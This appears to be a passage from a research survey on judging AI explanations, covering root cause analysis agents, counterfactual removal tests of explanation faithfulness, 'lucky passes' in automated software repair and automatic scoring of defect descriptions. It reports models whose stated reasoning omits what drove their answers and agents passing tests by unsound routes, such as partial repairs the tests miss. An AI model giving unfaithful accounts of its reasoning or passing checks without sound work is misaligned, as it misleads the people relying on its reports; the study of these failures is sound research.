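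In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues audited agents that work on raw telemetry. They ran the agent supplied with OpenRCA on all 335 failures with each of five models, 1,675 runs in total. The agent's controller reasons about the failure and sends instructions to an executor, which writes and runs code. An AI coding tool searched the runs for errors, and Kim and colleagues merged its findings into 12 pitfalls, each with a yes-or-no question such as "Did the agent mistake a symptom for the root cause?" The tool then answered these questions for the runs, and people verified its classifications.

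| Model | Fully correct | Misread data | Skipped relevant data | Took symptom for cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.5% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.4% | 69.3% | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.9% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Solar Pro 2 | 5.7% | 72.8% | 53.7% | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 34.2% |
| All runs | 7.5% | 71.2% | 63.9% | 39.9% |

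Other pitfalls included code that failed (27.2% of runs), reliance on a single kind of telemetry (26.9%), analysis of the wrong period (23.3%) and failure to check a finding against another source (18.6%). Some errors arose between the agent's controller and its executor, for instance when the executor's code did not match the controller's instructions.

Across the five models, the more accurate ones tended to misread data less often (rank correlation −0.9) but to mistake symptoms for causes more often (0.7). Claude Sonnet 4's code failed in 65.5% of its runs, so it may often have failed before finding a symptom that it could mistake for a cause. Five models are too few to establish either relationship, but the opposite signs show that a more accurate model need not reason better in every respect.

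Reading the data correctly was also far from enough for a fully correct answer. About 29% of runs contained no misreading, but only 7.5% of all runs were fully correct, so in at least 21% of all runs the agent read its data correctly and still missed part of the answer.

### What a transcript can hide

An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning reflects how it worked, which audits of that reasoning assume. They added descriptions of the common pitfalls to Claude Sonnet 4's instructions and ran it on 70 failures at a bank. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then misread the data in the same ways as before. Its diagnoses did not meaningfully improve, but a judge that credited stated caution would have rated it more careful.

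A bad transcript can also make a reliable diagnosis look unreliable. Qwen 3 (4B) may have recognised some faults from the pattern of alerts and added a path only because the answer format required one. The path would then be wrong and unfaithful, even though the recognition behind the label might have been reliable. Researchers can't tell from the transcript whether this happened, so they would have to change the input and see whether the diagnosis changed.

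### Rebuilding the evidence from the right answer

A wrong label may reflect a lack of evidence instead of bad reasoning. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* describes an audit that tries to separate the two. A program first extracts unusual readings from the telemetry, and a GPT-5.2 agent diagnoses the failure from them. A second GPT-5.2 agent then receives the correct answer and the first agent's transcript, and searches the extracted readings, logs and traces for a chain of evidence that leads to that answer.

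The second agent sorts each error in the component, fault type or start time into one of two classes. A *reasoning gap* means the evidence was available but the first agent did not reach the right conclusion. *Data ambiguity* means no source the auditor could access contained the necessary signal.

When the data are ambiguous, a true label can be impossible to derive from the evidence supplied. The telemetry may not show the fault, or the extraction program may have discarded the relevant readings. A model that names another cause equally consistent with the data is marked wrong, however well it reasoned. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore score below 100%, and some errors on the benchmark are not evidence about the quality of explanations. Xu and colleagues removed records with this problem from OpenRCA, but people who already know the answer may overlook some.

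The same hindsight makes the audit's count of ambiguous cases a lower bound. Suppose an auditor knows that the web shop's fault is a failing disk. The auditor might build a plausible chain of reasoning from a few slow disk readings, even if those readings fitted a network delay equally well. The audit would then record a reasoning gap rather than an ambiguous case, although nobody could have singled out the disk without knowing the answer.

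The audit covered 70 root causes, all from one deployment of the online shop, and the first agent was fully correct on 12 of them. In 69 cases, the faulty component had at least one unusual metric, so the agent usually had some sign of it. Fault types had the highest error rate and the largest share of data ambiguity.

A separate check of the labels' structure also found that in 26 of the 70 cases, a second injected fault occurred within the same 30-minute window, so evidence of one fault could be mistaken for evidence of the other. In all 25 cases where the label named a service, the fault type described a container, the package in which a single copy of a program runs. An answer that named the affected container might be more informative than the label and still be marked wrong.

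Two engineers also classified a sample of 30 errors. Their agreement with the audit was substantial to very high (kappa 0.70 and 0.92), and both agreed with it more than with each other (0.63). But both engineers knew the correct answers, so they judged the errors with hindsight, as the auditor had.

Using the audit's results to help the agent gave better evidence that many of the reasoning gaps were real. The researchers used the rebuilt chains to derive rules for telling faults apart, then gave these rules to the agent on a second deployment of the shop. Fully correct diagnoses rose from 11 to 28 out of 78. Rules that GPT-5.2 wrote from only the fault names and the list of metrics raised them to 15. The rebuilt chains must have contained information about real faults, although the difference in results between the two sets of rules fell just short of statistical significance after correction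 for multiple tests.

The same experiments give a reason to distinguish orderly reasoning from good reasoning. The agent's original instructions prescribed five steps, including a final review, and with them it solved 11 of the 78 cases. It solved 22 without the five steps or the extra rules, and 19 when the researchers deleted only the advice to prefer the component with the earliest anomaly. They suggest that this advice misled the agent because the earliest anomalies in a window were often left over from the previous fault. These gains could be due to chance, but a judge that rewarded a methodical transcript might well have preferred the less accurate agent.

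### Scoring the answer and the process separately

In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a system on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. The system keeps a structured record of its evidence, competing hypotheses, contradictions and remaining checks, and it may end an investigation without a firm conclusion. They used one GPT-5.4 prompt to score the final diagnosis against an engineer's account of the incident and another to score the record of the process.

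| System | Outcome score | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| JustDiag | 57.7 | 50.5 |
| Same design without these controls | 51.0 | 44.0 |
| RCAgent | 44.3 | 9.5 |
| Flow-of-Action | 42.8 | 9.3 |

The second and third rows differ by less than 7 points for outcome but more than 34 for process. Much of the process gap may be due to missing records, because RCAgent and Flow-of-Action do not export the kind that the judge scores. Bi and colleagues warn that low process scores indicate a lack of accountable records and do not prove that these systems are unable to produce a plausible account.

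The outcome score also measures more than label accuracy. Correctness makes up only 40% of it, while evidence and causal coherence make up 25% each and practical advice 10%. The two scores therefore overlap by design, so some agreement between them is inevitable.

On ten of the incidents, Bi and colleagues switched off the part of the system that ties findings to evidence. The outcome score fell from 53.6 to 49.1 and the process score from 53.8 to 35.4. The drop in outcome is small compared with the variation between incidents (a standard deviation of about 22), so the final diagnoses were almost as good, but the system gave much less that an engineer could check. Other changes moved the two scores in opposite directions. For example, with two competing hypotheses instead of four, the outcome score was higher (63.6 against 53.2) but the process score was lower (53.1 against 60.0).

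Two of the incidents show why neither score can replace the other. In the first, a flood of connections had overwhelmed a machine. The version without the controls confidently gave a saturated disk as the cause. JustDiag identified the flood as the more likely cause but reported that it needed one more check to rule out the alternatives. A label score that required a final answer might give JustDiag no credit, although its explanation was better.

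In the second incident, JustDiag marked the case resolved after assessing every claim under its leading hypothesis and finding no major contradictions. It attributed the incident to disk writes, but the engineer attributed it to a burst of incoming traffic that had exhausted the machine's resources. If the engineer was right, JustDiag's record supported the wrong cause even though it looked complete and consistent. The engineers' accounts can also be wrong, and Bi and colleagues treat them as strong references rather than ground truth.

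### Passing the test by an unsound route

In software repair, an agent changes a program in response to a bug report, and automatic tests determine whether the repair works. The test result is comparable to the label in anomaly diagnosis. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,815 repair attempts by eight models on 47 tasks, and 1,136 of the attempts passed.

The scoring needs no judge model. A program sorts each action into exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping. It then merges several successful attempts at the same task into a map of action sequences that worked, leaving out the attempt being scored. An attempt scores well if it covers the important steps in a sensible order, without repeating failed actions or skipping verification.

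By this measure, 122 of the passing attempts (10.7%) were "lucky passes", in which the agent reached a working repair by a poor process. The rate ranged from 0.5% of passes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Sahoo and colleagues sorted the lucky passes into five types:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeated trial and error | 42 |
| Partial repair that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| Short attempt without verification | 19 |
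| Unusual but valid approach | 15 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 |

Unusual but valid approaches are false alarms, and excluding them makes the overall rate 9.4%. The partial repairs show a weakness in the label, because more thorough tests would have failed them. The rate also depends on where Sahoo and colleagues set the cutoff between lucky and solid passes, and on a map built from successful attempts that may also have been lucky.

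Pass rate was a poor guide to the quality of the process in successful attempts. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.24. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate (77.3%) but came sixth on process, with 18.7% of its passes classed as lucky. GPT-4o came last on pass rate and third on process. The process ranking stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved, which suggests that GPT-4o did not rank higher on process just because it solved mainly easy tasks, where a clean process is more likely.

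Across individual attempts, however, a randomly chosen pass had a higher process score than a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time. Some of this agreement was built in, because Sahoo and colleagues had chosen the score's weights to separate passes from failures on an earlier set of attempts, but it held on new attempts. A pass is therefore evidence of a sound process in that attempt, even though a model's pass rate indicates little about how sound its process is when it succeeds.

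## Tests that change the input to see which reasons the model used

Because a transcript cannot show which evidence determined the label, researchers change the evidence and run the model again. Suppose an explanation attributes the label "network delay" to slow database queries. If the model did rely on the query times, it should choose that label less often when they are hidden. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) argues that attributing an answer to a stated premise requires this kind of experiment.

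*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults that such tests can reveal. An unsound explanation cites factors that did not influence the answer, and an incomplete one omits factors that did. Removing cited evidence tests for unsoundness, and removing uncited evidence tests for incompleteness.

### Correct answers and cited reasons in medicine

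Label accuracy doesn't limit faithfulness in principle, but correct labels might still tend to come with more faithful explanations. The closest test of this uses medical exam questions instead of anomalies. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 questions, each describing a patient and listing five possible answers. The models wrote out their reasoning, listed the clinical concepts behind their choice and picked an answer. Bolla and colleagues then removed five cited concepts from the question, one at a time, and asked again.

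Their causal faithfulness score is the share of removals that change the answer:

CFS = |{*c* ∈ *C* : *A*(*q* without *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)}| / |*C*|

Here *q* is the question, *C* is the set of cited concepts and *A* is the model's answer. If three of five removals change the answer, the score is 0.6.

On average, only 23.3% of cited concepts were necessary by this test. The score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones, so removing a cited concept changed incorrect answers almost twice as often. (These two scores imply an overall average nearer 25%, but the difference does not affect the comparison.) Bolla and colleagues conclude that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

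| Model | Accuracy | Changed by removal, correct answers | Changed by removal, wrong answers | Changed by removal, all answers | Changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 87% | 21% | 36% | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 9% | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82% | 30% | 52% | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 23% | 35% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 20% | 50% | 28% | 30% |
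| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 25% | 32% | 28% | 51% |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which GPT-4o-mini reworded each question three times with instructions to keep every clinical detail.

### Redundant clues

An answer can depend on a cited concept and still stay the same when that concept is removed. Suppose a patient's rash and travel history point to the same disease, and either would be enough for the model. Removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, so the score is zero even though the model used both.

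Correct answers probably have this kind of support more often than wrong ones. MiniMax scored 0.035 on the questions that most models answered correctly and 0.382 on the hardest ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models rely more on shortcuts when questions are easy, but easy questions may just contain more clues. They recommend that future work remove several concepts together, which would help separate the two explanations. If the rash and the travel history are both real reasons, removing both should change the answer.

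Researchers can also detect some of this hidden reliance by measuring how strongly the model prefers its answer. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removes one type of evidence from a case and scores the same candidate diagnoses again. In two cases, removing a history that hinted at myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, reduced that diagnosis's margin over the alternatives by 9.50 and 6.13. The top diagnosis changed only in the first case, so a test that counted changed answers would have missed the effect in the second.

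Evidence can also work against the correct diagnosis. In an influenza case, removing the skin findings increased influenza's margin by 3.75. In a lupus case, where skin findings are medically relevant, removing them reduced the margin by 7.50. A removal test should therefore record the direction of the effect as well as its size.

### Unstable answers

A model that is unsure of its answer may change it after any edit. Let *b* be the share of answers that would change whatever the edit, and let *n* be the share of the remaining removals in which the model needed the cited concept. The observed share of changed answers is then

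*f* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*n*

Suppose *n* is 0.15 for both correct and wrong answers, so the cited concepts matter equally in both groups. If *b* is 0.07 for correct answers and 0.29 for wrong ones, *f* is 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for wrong ones. These invented rates reproduce the gap that Bolla and colleagues found, even though faithfulness is the same in both groups.

Their data make this explanation plausible. They also asked each unchanged question ten times and found that the less consistent a model's answers were, the higher its faithfulness score (rank correlation −0.47). On the questions where MedGemma was least consistent, removing a cited concept changed its answer 90% of the time, which looks more like general instability than a diagnosis that depended on each of five reasons.

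The missing control is an edit of similar size that removes something the model did not cite. Only an effect larger than the control's would be evidence that the cited concepts mattered. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of chatbot behaviour, shows how to report such results. In its example, a model works through a piece of code correctly but then gives the wrong output range about 87% of the time. The report gives this baseline rate, pairs each supported cause with an edit and the measured change in rate, and lists the suspected causes whose removal had no effect.

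Rewording the question is a rough substitute for the missing control. For DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, removing a cited concept changed the answer clearly more often than rewording did, so at least some of the cited concepts probably mattered. For the other three models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removal did. But rewording alters the whole question, while a removal may delete only a phrase, so the rewording figures may overstate the baseline.

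### Concepts that were never in the question

The worked example in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* raises a further doubt, about whether some of the concepts a model cites were in the input at all. The case is a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show a low level of parathyroid hormone, and the concepts it cited included "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". The first is a diagnosis the model inferred, and the second restates its answer. Neither appears in the paper's summary of the case, so there seems to have been nothing to remove from the input.

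Yet in the example, the test counts both concepts as causal because the answer changed. One of the three rewordings of this question also changed the answer, although it kept the clinical details. The two concepts may therefore appear causal only because the model's answer is unstable. The test can also make the opposite error. If the model cites an inferred concept and its answer stays the same, the test counts the concept as unused, although the model may have inferred it again from the same symptoms.

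These objections make the 23.3% figure hard to interpret, and the study does not establish that explanations of correct answers are less faithful than those of wrong ones. It also does not support the opposite view, that a correct answer is a sign of a faithful explanation, since the scores were lower for correct answers in all six models. For OpenBioLLM, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

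The comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax is more reliable. Each answered 128 of the 150 questions correctly, and they were almost equally consistent across repeated runs (0.92 and 0.91) and equally stable under rewording. But removing a cited concept changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 33% of the time and MiniMax's only 13%. General instability is unlikely to explain that gap, and both models received the same questions with the same redundant clues. However, they cited different concepts, and MiniMax may have cited more that were absent from the text. Still, the two models differed greatly in how much their answers depended on the reasons they gave, despite their equal accuracy.

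### Comparing real effects with stated ones

*Walk the Talk? Measuring the Faithfulness of Large Language Model Explanations* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests both the evidence an explanation cites and the evidence it leaves out. (*Walk the Talk*, by He and colleagues, is a separate paper.) In the opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials, and its explanations mentioned traits, skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations were therefore incomplete, because gender had influenced the choice.

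The general method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions, each with one concept changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the difference between the answers before and after the change.
3. The second model checks how often the explanations present each concept as an influence. This share is the effect that the explanations imply.
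4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the causal effects and the implied effects across concepts. It is near 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter most.

The measure in the second step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *P*(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y* and *P*′(*y*) is its probability after the change, then

effect = Σ *P*′(*y*) ln[*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)]

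where the sum runs over all the answers. If there are several changed versions, the method averages their effects. Suppose a model answers "network delay" in 90% of runs and "failing disk" in 10%. If hiding a metric makes the split 50:50, the effect is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the split becomes 80:20, the effect is only about 0.04. The usual answer stays the same in the second case, so a test that looked only for a changed answer would probably record nothing.

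Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 medical exam questions. Each question provides little data, so they used a statistical model that shares information between questions.

| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
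| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the least advanced of the three, had the highest faithfulness estimate on both sets. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the results don't suggest that more capable models explain themselves more faithfully.

Explanations can get a high overall score despite a serious omission. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-3.5's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect (0.37), and received a faithfulness score of 0.72, but only 2% of them mentioned the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. An evaluation of diagnoses should therefore report the effect and citation rate of each piece of evidence as well as the correlation.

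Because this method samples repeatedly, random changes of answer affect it much less than a single rerun. It can still underestimate the effect of redundant clues, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. They also do not compare correct answers with incorrect ones, so their scores measure faithfulness in general but do not directly show whether correct answers have more faithful explanations.

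### The few tests in anomaly diagnosis

Researchers have rarely run such tests on anomaly diagnosis. The available examples are narrow in scope, and none compares how faithful explanations are when the label is right with how faithful they are when it is wrong.

One of the most informative tests changes the prompt but not the telemetry. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) gave a small language model a worked example from another incident, with step-by-step reasoning to the correct answer. When the example had the same root cause as the new incident, the model was right 56% of the time. Hiding the names in the example reduced accuracy to 21%. When the example had a different root cause, accuracy was 9%, and 44% of the answers copied the example's cause.

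Hiding the names may also have made the example harder to follow, but the copied wrong answers show that the name itself strongly influenced the model. An explanation based only on the new incident's telemetry would omit that influence. In 433 investigations (68%), a judge model also found that the final answer conflicted with the model's own written account of how the fault had spread.

Agents that use tools are harder to test because they can find the same information elsewhere. That may be why few supported diagnoses changed when Kwok and colleagues blocked access to the evidence path. None of the three unsupported correct diagnoses changed, but three cases are too few for a comparison. In another trial, they withheld the faulty program code from an agent investigating renamed columns. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62.5%, and the share of correct diagnoses that were unsupported rose from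 37.5% to 100%. The agent could still find the renamed column by inspecting the tables.

He and colleagues applied their test, which removes the most heavily weighted log event, to four older detectors that do not write explanations. On supercomputer logs, the change in the detector's confidence supported the weights in 61% of cases on average. The paper is inconsistent about what counts as support. It describes the test as counting a rise in confidence, but its training method rewards a fall.

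Of the four, NeuralLog most often had the true cause among its five most heavily weighted events (53%), but its weights had the lowest support rate (40%). Even for a simple detector, weights that point to the true cause don't necessarily show what drove the verdict.

The nearest equivalent for product photographs comes from Zhao and colleagues, who drew a box around the true defect. The box added information instead of removing it. A removal test would replace the marked defect, such as a scratch, with undamaged surface. As a control, it would also edit an equally large area elsewhere in the photograph.

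### Deleting the abnormal segment of a video

*Vad-R1* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a removal check to train a model that explains anomalies in video. The model reasons about a clip, judges it normal or abnormal and, if abnormal, gives the time range of the event. A program cuts out that range and runs the model on what remains. If the verdict changes to "normal", the original response earns an extra reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct verdict.

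If the first verdict is "normal", the program cuts a random segment from the beginning or end of the clip. If the verdict then changes to "abnormal", the response's score drops by 0.2, because the model may have based its first verdict on only a few frames.

Huang and colleagues argue that a change from "abnormal" to "normal" suggests that the deleted segment really was abnormal. But a model that consistently mistakes a hug for a fight would also change its verdict to "normal" when the hug is deleted, and its false alarm would receive the extra 0.5. The check measures whether the verdict depended on the segment, which is part of faithfulness, but not whether the verdict was right.

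Deleting a segment also doesn't test the stated reasons. An explanation might attribute the label "fight" to a raised fist when the model had responded to people running in the background of the same segment, and deleting the segment removes both. Long segments are also more likely to pass the test, since deleting most of a clip removes most of what could look abnormal. A control would delete a segment of the same length from another part of the video. A clip with two fights has the redundancy problem, because the second fight remains after the first is deleted.

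Huang and colleagues do not report how often deletion changed the verdict. When they added this reward to ordinary training, using 16 frames per video, precision rose only from 0.861 to 0.866, and the similarity of the reasoning to reference texts fell slightly. Adding a reward for response length as well raised precision to 0.882. These results show how much the check helped training, but not how faithful the explanations were.

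### A test for the slow web shop

A test of a diagnosis model needs to separate reliance on the fault's own signal from reliance on its downstream symptoms. In a car, for example, a faulty accelerator-pedal signal also disturbs the throttle. In *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation*, Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026) give language models summaries of simulated test drives that already separate "direct" evidence from "support" evidence further downstream. They write that the models' explanations show which kind of evidence the model relies on. But a model could copy the distinction from its prompt regardless of what determined its label, and Abboush and colleagues did not test for this by removing either kind of evidence.

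The missing experiment could be run cleanly on the slow web shop. The fault's own signal is the gap between the 205 milliseconds that a query takes at the web service and the 3 milliseconds of work that the database records. The downstream symptom is the rise in page time to 460 milliseconds. Changing only the database's recorded time, from 3 to 203 milliseconds, would change the correct diagnosis to a fault in the database, such as a failing disk, but leave queries and pages just as slow.

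The table gives invented results for two models, each run many times on every version. The last two columns show how often each model outputs "network delay".

| Change to the telemetry | Correct label | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | network delay | 96% | 96% |
| Raise the database's own time to 203 ms | failing disk | 4% | 90% |
| Hide the page times | network delay | 92% | 40% |
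| Hide a normal memory reading | network delay | 94% | 94% |

A model's reliance on a signal is the drop in its "network delay" answers after that signal is changed, minus the drop in the memory control. The first model's reliance is 92 − 2 = 90 points for the fault signal and 4 − 2 = 2 points for the symptom. The second model's is 4 points for the fault signal and 54 for the symptom. Both models are equally accurate on the original failure, and both might write the sound explanation that compares the two timings, but that explanation would be faithful only for the first model.

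Another version of the input should hide both the timings and the page times, because a model might use either one as a clue when the other is missing. A model might also answer "network delay" whenever the database's own time is short, without comparing it with anything. Lowering the query time at the web service to 5 milliseconds would reveal this, because it would remove the evidence of a delay on that link.

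When hiding a reading, it is better to delete it and mark it as unavailable than to fill in a normal value. A normal page time would indicate that pages are fast, which contradicts the slow queries. In his study of dementia prognosis, Kamalov found that values substituted for missing tests still received 12% to 23% of the total explanatory weight. Edited telemetry can also be inconsistent, since a failing disk would normally affect other readings. Researchers could check the results by injecting a real disk fault that produces the same page times.

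A model's explanation could include a prediction about whether a different database time would change its diagnosis, and researchers could then change the time to check. Kamalov did something similar with language models that explained another program's predictions. The models' statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction by at least 10 percentage points were right only 27% to 41% of the time. When a program checked the statements and returned the wrong ones for revision, accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. The uncorrected statements are the better measure of what an explanation reveals, because the revised ones draw on the results of the program's checks.

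With 50 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is at most 10 percentage points, so the test could detect only large effects in a single failure. To learn whether correct labels indicate faithful explanations, researchers would need to repeat the test on many failures, including some that the model first labelled wrongly. They could then compare the evidence each explanation cites with the evidence that affected the label. They would do this separately for right and wrong labels that were equally stable in repeated runs.

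## Checking the text of explanations against known facts

Repeating a removal test on many failures requires many runs. Comparing the statements in an explanation with known facts, such as the type and position of a defect, takes less computation. This check measures factual correctness but not faithfulness.

### From free text to checkable claims

AnomalyJev, Wang and colleagues' automatic checker for explanations of product photographs, first extracts the claims from an explanation. A small language model reads the text without seeing the photograph or the correct answer, then answers 15 fixed multiple-choice questions about it. These include whether the text describes a defect, what type of defect it is, and which cells of a 3 × 3 grid it is in. The model scores each option and picks the highest instead of writing an answer, so the same text always yields the same claims. A program then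 compares the claimed verdict, type and location with the photograph's label and mask.

Extraction can also go wrong. At first, the extraction model assigned a defect type to every text that mentioned a defect without naming its type, because every training text that claimed a defect also named its type. After Wang and colleagues added rewritten training examples with the details removed, the model processed 83% of such texts correctly.

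Let *v* be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a defective product, *n* is the number of details the text states (type, location or both), *w* is how many of them are wrong and *r* is how many are right. With the default weights, the scores are:

- Factual correctness = *v* × [1 − 0.5*e* − 0.25(*w* − *e*)/max(*n* − 1, 1)], where *e* is 1 if any stated detail is wrong and 0 otherwise
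- Completeness = *v* × (0.5 + 0.25*r*)

Suppose a hazelnut has a crack at the top left and a model writes, "Yes, there is a cut at the top left." The verdict and location are right, but "cut" and "crack" are separate defect types for hazelnuts. With *v* = 1, *n* = 2, *w* = 1 and *r* = 1, correctness is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and completeness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Other answers would score as follows:

| Explanation | Correctness | Completeness |
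|---|---|---|
| "Yes, there is a crack at the top left." | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes, there is a cut at the top left." | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "Yes, there is a hole at the bottom right." | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Yes, there is a defect." | 1 | 0.5 |
| "No, the nut is intact." | 0 | 0 |

The bare verdict gets full marks for correctness because its only claim is true, but it scores no higher on completeness than a text that gives both the wrong type and the wrong location. Used alone, the correctness score would reward models for stating as little as possible. AnomalyGPT, which ranked first of 11 models on correctness, writes template texts that seldom include a wrong type or location. It often states how many anomalies there are, but the program doesn't check that number.

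A defect-free product has no defect type or location to check, so both scores equal *v*, and the explanation score for those photographs is the same as label accuracy.

### How far the verdict predicts expert ratings

Wang and colleagues tested AnomalyJev against their experts' ratings of the 640 explanations, which came from 11 models. The two experts, who also co-wrote the paper, did not know which model had written each explanation. The table gives rank correlations with the first expert's ratings on the main set of photographs.

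| Evaluator | Knows the true defect | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | through a reference text | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | through a reference text | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | through a reference text | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one-line instruction | no | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, detailed criteria | yes | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed criteria | yes | 0.97 | 0.88 |
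| Claude Sonnet 5.5, detailed criteria | yes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| AnomalyJev | yes | 0.94 | 0.89 |

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore measure similarity to a reference text. They agree poorly with the experts, probably because "a cut at the top left" and "a crack at the top left" are worded almost identically even though they name different defects. AnomalyJev comes close to the best judge models and costs about $0.06 per 1,000 explanations, compared with $8.85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

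The same ratings provide a test of label accuracy as a proxy for factual correctness. When Wang and colleagues scored each explanation only by whether its verdict was right, the rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.87 for correctness and 0.61 for completeness. On VisA, a set of photographs that AnomalyJev had not been trained on, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.70.

Much of the 0.87 correlation follows from the rating rules, so it supports the proxy less strongly than its size suggests. The experts had to give the lowest mark to any explanation with a wrong verdict, whatever else it contained. Half of the 440 explanations in the main set concerned defect-free products, where the verdict alone determined the mark.

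The defect-free products also raise AnomalyJev's agreement with the experts. Its correctness scores correlate almost perfectly with theirs on those products, but on structural defects such as cracks the correlation is 0.72, compared with 0.84 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A defect's type and location are still labels. AnomalyJev checks for them in free text and MMAD uses multiple-choice questions, but neither tests whether the cause is correct. An explanation could attribute the crack to a nonexistent worn roller without losing points. The experts were also instructed not to count speculation about causes or consequences as an invented detail, so close agreement with them provides no evidence about whether the stated causes are correct.

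Within these limits, Wang and colleagues found that models specialised in anomalies had no consistent advantage. Across 11,586 explanations, the five specialised models averaged 0.50 for correctness and 0.54 for completeness, and the six general ones averaged 0.44 and 0.51. With so few models, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37 and 0.42). A general model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, had the highest completeness, while the specialised AnomalyR1 came ninth. All the models struggled with logical anomalies, such as missing parts. Their completeness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.49 on the photographs that include such anomalies and from 0.50 to 0.75 on those with only structural defects.

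### Correlating explanation scores with accuracy

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary photographs to test label accuracy as a proxy for more qualities of an explanation. Four models saw a few labelled pictures of objects, textures, flowers or pets, then assigned a new picture to one of two to four classes. They gave either a label alone or a label with an explanation written as plain language, a list of visible features, if–then rules, or statements in a formal logic.

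A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking Mini, graded 4,608 explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities: coverage of the picture's main features, absence of invented features, correct counts, readability, conciseness, specificity, use of features that distinguish the chosen class from the others, compliance with instructions, and logical coherence. The judge saw the new picture and the predicted label, but not the correct label.

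The use of distinguishing features had the most consistent link with accuracy. Its rank correlation with a correct label was 0.30 to 0.35 in the first three formats and 0.21 in formal logic. The correlation for logical coherence reached 0.36 in plain language but was 0.04 in formal logic. Coverage and specificity had weaker correlations, between about 0.13 and 0.18 in every format. In formal logic, correct counts and conciseness had no detectable link with accuracy.

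These correlations are low partly because the models were seldom wrong. If 7% of answers were wrong, no two explanations had the same score, and every wrong answer's explanation scored lower than every right answer's, the rank correlation would be only √3 × √(0.07 × 0.93), or about 0.44. Ties are common on a five-point scale and can raise that maximum, but a correlation of 0.35 here is a stronger link than it looks. Right answers tended to come with more discriminating explanations.

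Even so, a correct answer was a poor indicator of the quality of an individual explanation. In plain language, the models were right about 94% of the time, but their average score for distinguishing features was 3.7 out of 5. A score of 3 means between one third and two thirds of the cited features set the chosen class apart. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also describe a model that can name a flower's species correctly but misstate its number of petals.

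The scoring method may also have strengthened the link. A picture of a tulip contains few features that favour "rose" over "tulip", so an explanation for the wrong label can hardly score well on distinguishing features. A judge that recognises the tulip may also mark down the argument for "rose", despite instructions to ignore whether the answer is right.

Factual correctness was among the qualities the judge measured least well. Three researchers graded a sample of 192 explanations, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.66 for distinguishing features, but only 0.38 for the absence of invented features and 0.23 for correct counts. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the 0.38 correlation to a lack of variation in the scores, since most explanations scored near the maximum.

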